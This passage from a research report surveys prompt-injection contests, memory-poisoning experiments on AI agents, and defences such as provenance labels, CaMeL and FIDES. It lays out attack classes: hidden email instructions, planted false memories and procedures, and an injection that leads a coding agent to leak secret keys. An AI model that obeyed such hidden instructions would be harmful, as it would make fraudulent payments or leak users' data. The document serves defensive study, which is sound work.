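The one-way pattern has two other possible explanations. First, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge, participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may have worked on several weaker models before anyone tried them on the strongest. Second, the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 necessarily came from scenarios in which it failed, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Attacks on Qwen3 VL came from a wider mix of scenarios. Comparing transfer rates within the same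 scenarios would help separate the effect of the attack from that of the scenario.

An attacker who has found a way past the best model has a good chance against the rest, so a firm shouldn't count on a weaker backup model to resist an attack that has beaten its main one. Developers can also learn from attacks on their competitors' models. But a test set made up mostly of attacks on weak models would make a strong model look safer than it is. The set of 2,679 attacks has this problem, since 344 originally targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 targeted Opus 4.5. The full set's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 2.5%.

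### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

More capable models tended to be more secure, but the relationship was weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. A correlation of −1 would mean that security rises in perfect step with capability, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The result implies that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in success rates.

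The correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). If capability and security were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a mild harmful one. Several of the models also come from the same developers, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

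Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its raw capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the success rate fell as capability increased, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. In the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues likewise found that o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness, and that the much larger GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly more robust than GPT-4o.

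Newer models aren't reliably safer. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. CAISI concludes that buyers need security comparisons between models because they can't infer a model's security from its capability.

### How far the results apply

Like the automated attackers, contestants had more information than most thieves would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. As with automated tests, "upper bound" is too strong. The rates also exclude attacks that build up over several exchanges, such as when a fake supplier sends three harmless emails and then asks for money in the fourth.

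The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on the skills and habits of a few dozen people. The published margins of error, less than a fifth of a percentage point for each setting, are probably too narrow, because thousands of attempts by one person aren't independent evidence. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact success rates, because the organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant. Most models also attracted a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, and that number had no clear relationship with the success rate.

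Most of the models also ran with thinking switched off, so they didn't write out their reasoning before acting. The organisers did this to be fair to models that lack the feature. When they reran the collected attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 30% with thinking and 35% without, which suggests a small benefit. Thinking isn't sufficient protection, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had it switched on and did worst of all. In the first contest, Zou and colleagues found that thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

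The organisers also asked developers to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, so the results describe the models alone.

Some of the companies involved also had a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan sells security testing and monitoring for agents. Anthropic proposed the second contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Employees of OpenAI and Meta, whose models were also tested, co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names guarded against favouritism by participants, but the scenarios could still have happened to suit one developer's training. The British and American government institutes received the full set of attacks and can rerun them, which provides some protection against bias.

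### Later rounds

Developers have since replaced the leading models from both contests. Gray Swan planned to repeat the second contest quarterly but has done so more often. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a freely downloadable model, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. As of 1 December 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page had no results from any of these rounds.

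Newer models have instead faced attacks collected from the Arena. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic adopted because its models had nearly saturated ART. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published in July.

| Model | Attack success within 15 tries |
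|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust yet on the same type of test.

These figures aren't comparable to the 0.5% for Opus 4.5, because a contest rate includes every failed idea, while a benchmark contains only attacks that have worked before. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is about nine times the model's rate in the contest.

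Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on that company's own models and on freely downloadable ones, so that the company can train better defences, and withholds the rest. A company's benchmark score may therefore partly reflect training on attacks similar to those in the test.

In November 2026, Reflection AI described a three-week public contest that was then under way, sponsored by several leading developers. The contest targets production agents, including the software that runs the model and coordinates its tools, so it could provide evidence about complete products, which the Arena's tests of bare models did not provide.

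## Experiments on the integrity of agent memory

In Gray Swan's second contest, attackers had to succeed within a single conversation turn. Memory poisoning can take effect much later, as when the office assistant pays next month's invoice to the outsider's account. An agent's memory has integrity if its contents are accurate, of known origin and not altered by an outsider. To test this, researchers need at least two sessions, one to expose the agent to hostile content and a later one to check whether that content still has an effect.

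### How agents store and recall information

An agent's short-term memory is its context, which disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory takes several forms. Summaries condense conversations too long for the context. Notes are short statements, such as a supplier's account number. Searchable records can hold thousands of past exchanges and documents, from which the software picks those most similar to the current request. Some agents also save procedures, sets of steps to repeat on similar tasks. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) consider procedures an especially valuable target because they directly govern what the agent does.

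Dash and colleagues describe four ways for content to enter an agent's long-term memory. A text may contain an instruction to remember something. The developer's standing instructions may direct the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The software may compress a long conversation into a summary. The agent may turn a task it has just completed into a procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what is worth keeping, often under vague instructions.

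Agents also differ in how stored content returns to the context. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes, another agent, loads a copy of its saved memory at the start of every session. In both, the model tends to treat recalled content as trusted knowledge.

### Why a stored falsehood is hard to catch

Filters for hostile input mostly look for text that gives the agent orders, so they may miss false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how such statements affect Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. The experiment used 120 questions from a standard test of long-term recall, each with its answer hidden among about 50 chat sessions. For each question, a language model wrote three short false exchanges, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists on a user's music account.

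These 360 false records made up 1.2% of the memory but cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis's filter had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, yet it rejected none of the false records. A filter would need the right number for comparison to recognise a wrong one. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the questions in advance, so the false records closely matched them and came first in every search, but nobody refined the attack after the first draft.

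Storage can also remove the clues that would make a person suspicious. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), describes how an agent that rewrites outside content as its own note can drop the source and the suspicious wording but keep the instruction. *MemSecBench*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date. By July the note looks like any other supplier preference, and the agent pays an obsolete account. An attacker who plants a memory also has to get past the defences only once, rather than each time as with a prompt injection.

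### Planting in one session and checking in another

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, each of which has three steps:

1. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the material for it contains hostile content.
2. After the session, a language model inspects the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction, including reworded versions.
3. In a new session, the user asks about a related subject, and the testers check whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction.

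The cases cover six classes of attack. In explicit command insertion, the content includes an instruction to remember something. In conditional command insertion, the instruction takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply. Salience-driven compaction poisoning uses repetition to make a claim seem important enough to include in a summary. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a falsehood as the kind of fact the agent normally keeps. False precedent insertion supplies an invented record of a past success, and skill-procedure insertion leads the agent to save a procedure with a harmful step.

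The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. They calculated the rate of later use only for cases where the agent had stored the instruction, so multiplying it by the storage rate gives the share of all attacks that succeeded at both stages.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Used later, if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Used later, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
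| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

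OpenClaw was about as likely to store and then use a conditional command as an explicit one (9.4% against 8.1%). A test that only inspected its memory would make conditional commands look almost four times as dangerous (67.9% against 18.3%). Testing both stages also widens the gap between agents. Hermes stored hostile instructions about twice as often as OpenClaw on average, but it was about eight times as likely to store one and then use it. Much of that gap probably comes from Hermes loading its memory into every session.

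Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two agents on one model, which is weak support for a general rule. In the email, Slack and web cases, the testers also labelled the hostile text as untrusted outside data, which may have made the agents more cautious than they would be in real use.

*MemSecBench* divides the later session into more stages. Chen and colleagues ran its 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the hostile content entered memory in 84% of cases, was recalled in 76%, influenced the agent's decisions in 54%, and caused the intended harm in 50%. The largest drop came between recalling the content and its influencing decisions, so the model stopped more attacks than the memory system did.

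### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo*, by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), tests how much the memory software matters. It joins AgentDojo's tasks into runs of up to 60 sessions and carries the simulated workplace and the agent's memory from one session to the next. The hostile text appears once, in the result of a tool call. The paper compares five open-source systems: A-MEM, which keeps linked notes; Graphiti, which keeps a network of related facts; Letta, which keeps a layered memory whose core is always in the context; Mem0, which keeps a list of extracted facts; and Memora, which keeps facts linked to the original episodes.

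The benchmark measures each stage separately. Insertion means that at least part of the hostile text is in memory after the session in which the text appeared. Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which some of that text returns to the context. Yang and colleagues also record whether the text came back from the original record (persistence) or from records that later sessions had created or contaminated (propagation). They measure the cumulative effect as both the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted and the share of runs in which it did so at least once.

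The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on runs within one type of workplace. For the last column, an automated process revised the hostile text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Inserted | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
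| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

Multiplying the retrieval rate by the rate at which the agent obeyed after retrieval gives the share of later tasks in which both happened. For A-MEM, that is 89.8% × 23.4%, or 21.0%. Multiplying the first two columns would be a mistake, because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which insertion failed.

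Graphiti stored the hostile text almost every time but returned it in only a third of later sessions. In one run the researchers examined, the full text was in storage, but the facts Graphiti returned did not include it. Letta had more affected tasks than Graphiti, but they were concentrated in fewer runs. For a firm that could lose everything in one bad payment, the share of runs affected is the better measure.

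The revised text raised the share of affected tasks in Letta from 15% to 46%. The retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, so most of the increase came from the agent obeying the text more often once it had recalled it. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the revised instruction in only 4% of the sessions in which the instruction first appeared, but did so later in 30% of runs.

Yang and colleagues also filled the memories with about 50 sessions of ordinary chat before runs that mixed several kinds of work. Retrieval and harm were lower in all five systems than in similar runs that started with empty memories. Letta's retrieval rate dropped from 56% to 8%, and the attack no longer affected any later task. Tests on a new agent may therefore overstate the danger to one that has worked for months, although Memora still failed in 45% of runs.

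Memora and A-MEM also gave the most correct answers about the earlier chats, at 75% and 77%, compared with 64% to 70% for the others. Better recall seems to come with greater exposure to attack. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four memory systems. Raising the number of retrieved records from one to seven increased correct answers without an attack from 25–29% to 53–64%, and attack success from 5–12% to 36–54%.

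### Can the attacker write to memory directly?

Some experiments begin with the hostile record already in memory. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, planted records that the agent would recall when a request contained a certain trigger. Dash and colleagues object that giving the attacker direct access to memory limits what such experiments can show about real agents. An employee who can edit the office assistant's notes has direct access, but a stranger who can only send email does not.

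MINJA, a 2025 attack, poisons an agent's memory using only queries to the agent. In the reported tests, it inserted content into memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) notes that those tests largely used idealised conditions. The attacker must also be able to query the agent as a user, so other users are at risk only if the agent's memory is shared between users. *MemSecBench* excludes records placed directly in memory, but in some of its cases the attacker writes the user's message, and the benchmark doesn't model how the attacker gained that access.

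Assuming that the attacker has direct access to memory amounts to setting the storage rate to 100%, and published stage rates show how much this matters. For policy-conformant facts on OpenClaw, the overall success rate would rise from 0.5% to 5.9%, about twelve times what an outsider could achieve. For compaction poisoning on Hermes, it would rise only from 60% to 70%. These estimates are rough, since an attacker with direct access could also choose the exact wording of the record.

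In *MemoryDojo*, the assumption of direct access would make little difference for four of the five systems, which stored the hostile text at least 98% of the time. The benchmark passes every finished session to the memory software, so the model never decides what to save. Results vary far more when it does. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6% of planted items and Llama 4 Maverick saved all of them. Direct access is therefore a reasonable shortcut for testing software that saves everything, but a poor one for testing an agent that chooses what to save.

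Removing the assumption doesn't guarantee a realistic test. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticises an attack through web pages that works only if the agent stores the same content hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. But indirect routes can be very effective. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents and found that false memories arriving through tools or other agents corrupted behaviour more often than those from user input.

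### Checking content before saving it

The obvious defence is to screen content before it enters memory. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors for this purpose. PromptArmor, the best, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. DataFilter caught only 23% of attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless content. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks didn't help much.

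Screening an agent's memory has little downside when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations. A language model that checked each turn before storage blocked nine of 2,250 turns and increased the agent's token use by 1.5%. A model that checked memories at retrieval increased token use by 3% and withheld at least one memory for 15% of questions. In a blind audit of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified withholding them. Neither check measurably reduced the share of correct answers, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

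Saving less information can also protect an agent from memory attacks. When Zang and colleagues let agents keep only the most useful 30% to 50% of each conversation, attacks generally succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with 37% to 64% when the agents kept everything. However, the agents also answered fewer questions correctly. The choice of memory software can reduce this trade-off. Agents using the memory system Mem0 retained about half as much information as those using LangMem and suffered fewer successful attacks, yet both groups answered about 53% of questions correctly when there was no attack.

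### Tracking where a memory came from

Provenance tracking attaches a source to each record, so that the agent or its software can treat a supplier's email differently from something the user said. Motwani's experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. Six models acted as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The assistant learned 20 details from its user and 15 legitimate ones from outside documents, while other documents contained 30 planted items. Motwani repeated this five times per model under three conditions: no labels, labels that the model could see, and labels that the software enforced. Under enforcement, an untrusted memory could not lead to a payment or data transfer until the user confirmed it.

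| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels protected only the models that followed them, and a firm can't be sure its model will still follow them after the next update. Enforcement worked for every model, but the remaining weakness was that the user could approve bad requests. Llama's 5% rate was measured with a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% when the user approved half.

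With no attacker present, the assistant completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100%. The figure was the same for all six models because 15 of the 105 requests with a known right answer were the first to rely on a particular outside fact, and each of these required one exchange with the user. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of new outside facts, not the number of requests. Being asked once about each supplier's new account number seems an acceptable burden for a small firm. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, while a real owner might copy the number from the fraudulent email.

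Visible labels without enforcement were more disruptive for the cautious models. When the software merged the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject, the result became untrusted, so the model asked the user again. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without help.

Another approach is to rank trusted memories higher in search results. Aegis adds up several scores for each record, including similarity to the question (with weight *w*ₛ) and trust in the source (with weight *w*ₜ). The trust scores of the user's own statements and outside content differ by 0.7, so an outside record comes first if its advantage in similarity is greater than

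0.7 × *w*ₜ ÷ *w*ₛ

With the product's original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this threshold was 0.175. Karunanidhi's false records had an advantage of 0.32, and the defence made no significant difference. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.54 and the share of correct answers from 32% to 48%. But when the genuine answers came from outside sources and there was no attack, the new weights hid all of them, and correct answers fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of search results that untrusted records can occupy, but hasn't tested this.

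Labels also have to stay attached when the agent rewrites its records. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways to disguise an untrusted origin: the agent's summaries, a trusted tool that repeats the content, and false corroboration. Such attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. Louck's system fixes a record's origin when the agent first writes it and keeps that origin in every later version. This reduced the success rate to 0% with no loss of usefulness on legitimate tasks. According to Motwani, however, the system also asks the user to confirm actions based on uncorroborated outside content, so the usefulness figure leaves out the time users spend confirming. Tracking origins takes negligible computation. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each record and stores its history in less than a millisecond per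 operation.

Tracking a record's source can't help when the attack comes through a trusted source. Zang and colleagues found that isolating records from untrusted sources nearly eliminated an attack delivered through tools but did little against MINJA, which works through user queries.

### Short-lived memory

Developers could reduce the risks of persistent memory by shortening how long it lasts. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents* describes a proposal from a workshop report that the security company produced with RAND and Schmidt Sciences. Under this proposal, each task gets a new copy of the agent, which starts from a trusted baseline and is retired afterwards. Lessons worth keeping go into a separate store, which must itself be protected. Palo Alto Networks gives no measurements for the proposal.

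Motwani tested a milder version in which untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. Under the enforced defence, the assistant lacked a needed detail in 1% to 7% of requests, partly because some models had never saved it. Expiry also has to cover the agent's own notes. It had no effect on attacks when Motwani applied it only to word-for-word tool output, because the agent had already copied the content into its notes.

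Time alone doesn't reliably stop a planted instruction from affecting an agent. In *MemoryDojo*'s longest runs, the instruction affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems, but in Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

### Repairing poisoned records

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or undoing it. Rolling an agent back to an earlier saved state would erase everything it has legitimately learned since, so experiments on repair try to remove only the bad records.

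After a successful poisoning, Chen and colleagues gave each agent a general request to clean up its memory. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86% of cases, but also kept all the required legitimate memory in only 56%. Success depended on the whole combination of components. With the same memory system, A-MEM, the success rate was 93% for OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 and 21% for Hermes running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

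Agent memory is easier to repair if each record is labeled with its source. Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item, then checked what was left in the agents' memory. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved were still there, compared with none when labels were used. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were removed along with the planted ones.

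DREAM, which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, doesn't need to know the source. It assumes that only a small fraction of records are poisoned and that these are less stable than the rest. Memory software typically represents each record as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. DREAM adds a little random noise to these numbers and calculates a stability score from how the record responds. It treats a record as suspicious if

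stability score < mean − *η* × standard deviation

where *η* sets how strict the test is. The search score of each record is its similarity to the question times a weight between 0 and 1. Over repeated rounds, DREAM multiplies the weight of a suspicious record by *e*^(−*λ*), where *λ* grows with the evidence against it, and restores the weight of stable records that have proved useful. The poisoned record stays in storage, but the agent becomes less and less likely to retrieve it.

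In tests on a health records agent running GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2% and raised correct answers from 71% to 85%. Against MINJA, attack success fell from 91% to 2%, and correct answers rose from 70% to 77%. DREAM took 178 seconds for ten queries, while the four defences that Liu and colleagues compared it with took 214 to 433 seconds. The gains in correct answers were measured on agents with poisoned memories, so they don't show whether DREAM would make an agent that nobody has attacked less accurate.

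One result suggests that DREAM is fragile. Its stability score is the sum of three components, one of which is only a rescaled version of another. Without the rescaled component, AgentPoison's success rate rose from 2% to 77%, although each of the other two components kept it below 4% when used alone. Both attacks are older than DREAM, so neither could have been designed to evade it. Since the stability score doesn't depend on whether a record is true, DREAM may well miss plainly worded falsehoods like those that got past Aegis's filter.

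## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

In Motwani's memory experiment, enforced labels protected every model because ordinary software, not the model, decided whether an untrusted memory could lead to a payment. Other designs apply the same idea to everything an agent does. Their designers expect a hidden instruction to mislead the model eventually, just as adaptive attackers have got past filters and trained defences. They therefore build the surrounding software to limit the harm a misled model can do.

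Part of the evidence for such a design is an argument or proof that, if its assumptions hold, no attack can make the agent take certain actions. A benchmark then measures how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

### Least privilege and six patterns

The oldest rule is least privilege, or minimal access, one of the ten principles from Singapore. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating an agent's model the way an operating system treats any program, as something that might misbehave. It examines 11 published attacks on agent products and traces at least six of them partly to excess privilege. In one, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for a common network test. An attacker could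 use a hidden instruction to make the agent leak a developer's secret keys through that command.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its maker can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's needs change with each request. Permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still email out secrets.

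*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this rule.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
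| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
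| Dual LLM | A planning model never sees untrusted text, and a model without tools reads it | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

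One of their examples, close to the office assistant's work, is an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email the details to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a separate model processes each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The sender of a hostile file can get it counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending an actual invoice.

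### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds labels to the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the owner of the small firm asks the office assistant to pay Friday's invoice from the paper supplier.

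1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email under a name, so the planning model never sees the text.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number.
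4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Anything calculated from that value inherits the restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's policies and blocks calls that break them.

Fixing the program before the agent reads outside text gives the agent control-flow integrity, which means that the text can't add steps to the program. The text can still influence which branches the program takes. If the program pays overdue invoices at once and schedules the rest, a false due date can trigger an immediate payment.

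The policies deal with harm inside the planned steps. The table shows how both protections apply to the payment request, using a policy that allows payments only to accounts on a list the owner maintains.

| What the hostile email attempts | Fixed program only | Fixed program and approved accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second payment | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replace the supplier's account number | Possible | Blocked |
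| Raise the amount | Possible | Possible |
| Put a false statement in the owner's summary | Possible | Possible |

The owner's wording also matters. If the owner asks the agent to pay all of this week's invoices, the resulting program pays whatever looks like an invoice, so a thief could send a fake one without hiding any instructions in it. Only the list of approved accounts would stop that payment.

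CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run, including rules that require something to happen eventually. For example, the owner could require a receipt after every payment.

### Labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that chooses its actions one at a time. Information-flow control, a decades-old technique, attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data can go. In FIDES, each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

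When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES enforces two basic policies. An agent can take an action with serious consequences only if the action is based on trusted data, and it can send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can combine or relax these policies for particular tools.

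Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted results from its planning model, but FIDES lets the model open them. If it does, its context becomes untrusted, and it can no longer take actions that require a trusted context. The planning model can avoid this by asking a quarantined model a restricted question, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. A hostile email might cause a false yes, but a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction.

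In the FIDES team's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data cut the number to 21, and enforcing the policies cut it to zero. However, the ordinary agent completed 99% of banking tasks, while FIDES with policies completed 53%. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid when the file is untrusted.

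### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL depends on correct policies. If someone has already put the outsider's account on the approved list, CaMeL will let the payment through. Researchers still have no reliable way to turn a user's ordinary instructions into formal policies and check that nothing was lost. Asking another language model to write them brings back the uncertainty the design was meant to remove.

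CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, according to the threat model in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Neither design protects against a poisoned tool description or hostile text that the owner pastes into a request, because these attacks reach the planning model before it writes the program.

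The software that tracks labels must also work correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter updated labels only along the branch the program took, so a value that depended on a secret could stay marked as public. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted. CaMeL also retried failed programs outside the tracked part of the system, so repeated failures could gradually reveal secret data.

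FIDES blocks direct copying of secrets, but an observer could still infer information from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately because they judged that closing it would rule out too many useful actions.

Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used the proof checker Lean to verify that the language's labels follow every flow of information. Their theorems rule out tracking errors like CaMeL's, but a developer must still label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Their agent, Randori, can also "endorse" untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted for a particular purpose. It decides on endorsements while planning, before it sees any outside data.

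Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels show where a payment instruction came from, but not whether it is legitimate. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's own evaluation included the same kind of failure, which its designers place outside their threat model. *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, a funder's account from Schmidt Sciences, is therefore too generous in crediting CaMeL with stopping "all known prompt injection attacks".

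### The cost in completed tasks

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo with very different results. The table includes the banking tests by Garby and colleagues and a test of all four workplaces reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival design.

| Test | Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
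| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Randori | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| All four workplaces | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

The banking percentages come from 16 tasks, each run three times, and have margins of error of about 19 to 27 points either way. The two teams whose systems compete with CaMeL ran these tests, and they may not have tuned CaMeL as well as its own designers would have. SecureClaw completed 61% of the ordinary tasks in the same test but let some attacks through.

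The banking results understate the value of CaMeL's policies because AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the defense. The results suggest that the policies prevent nearly half of the tasks that would otherwise be completed and stop only five attacks. But in two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool or file that the user's task never calls for, so fixing the program in advance is generally enough to stop it. An attacker who knew the design would instead try to change the account number in a planned payment.

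In two of the five successful attacks, the fixed program did not restrict anything. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The attacker could then use the file to choose any of them.

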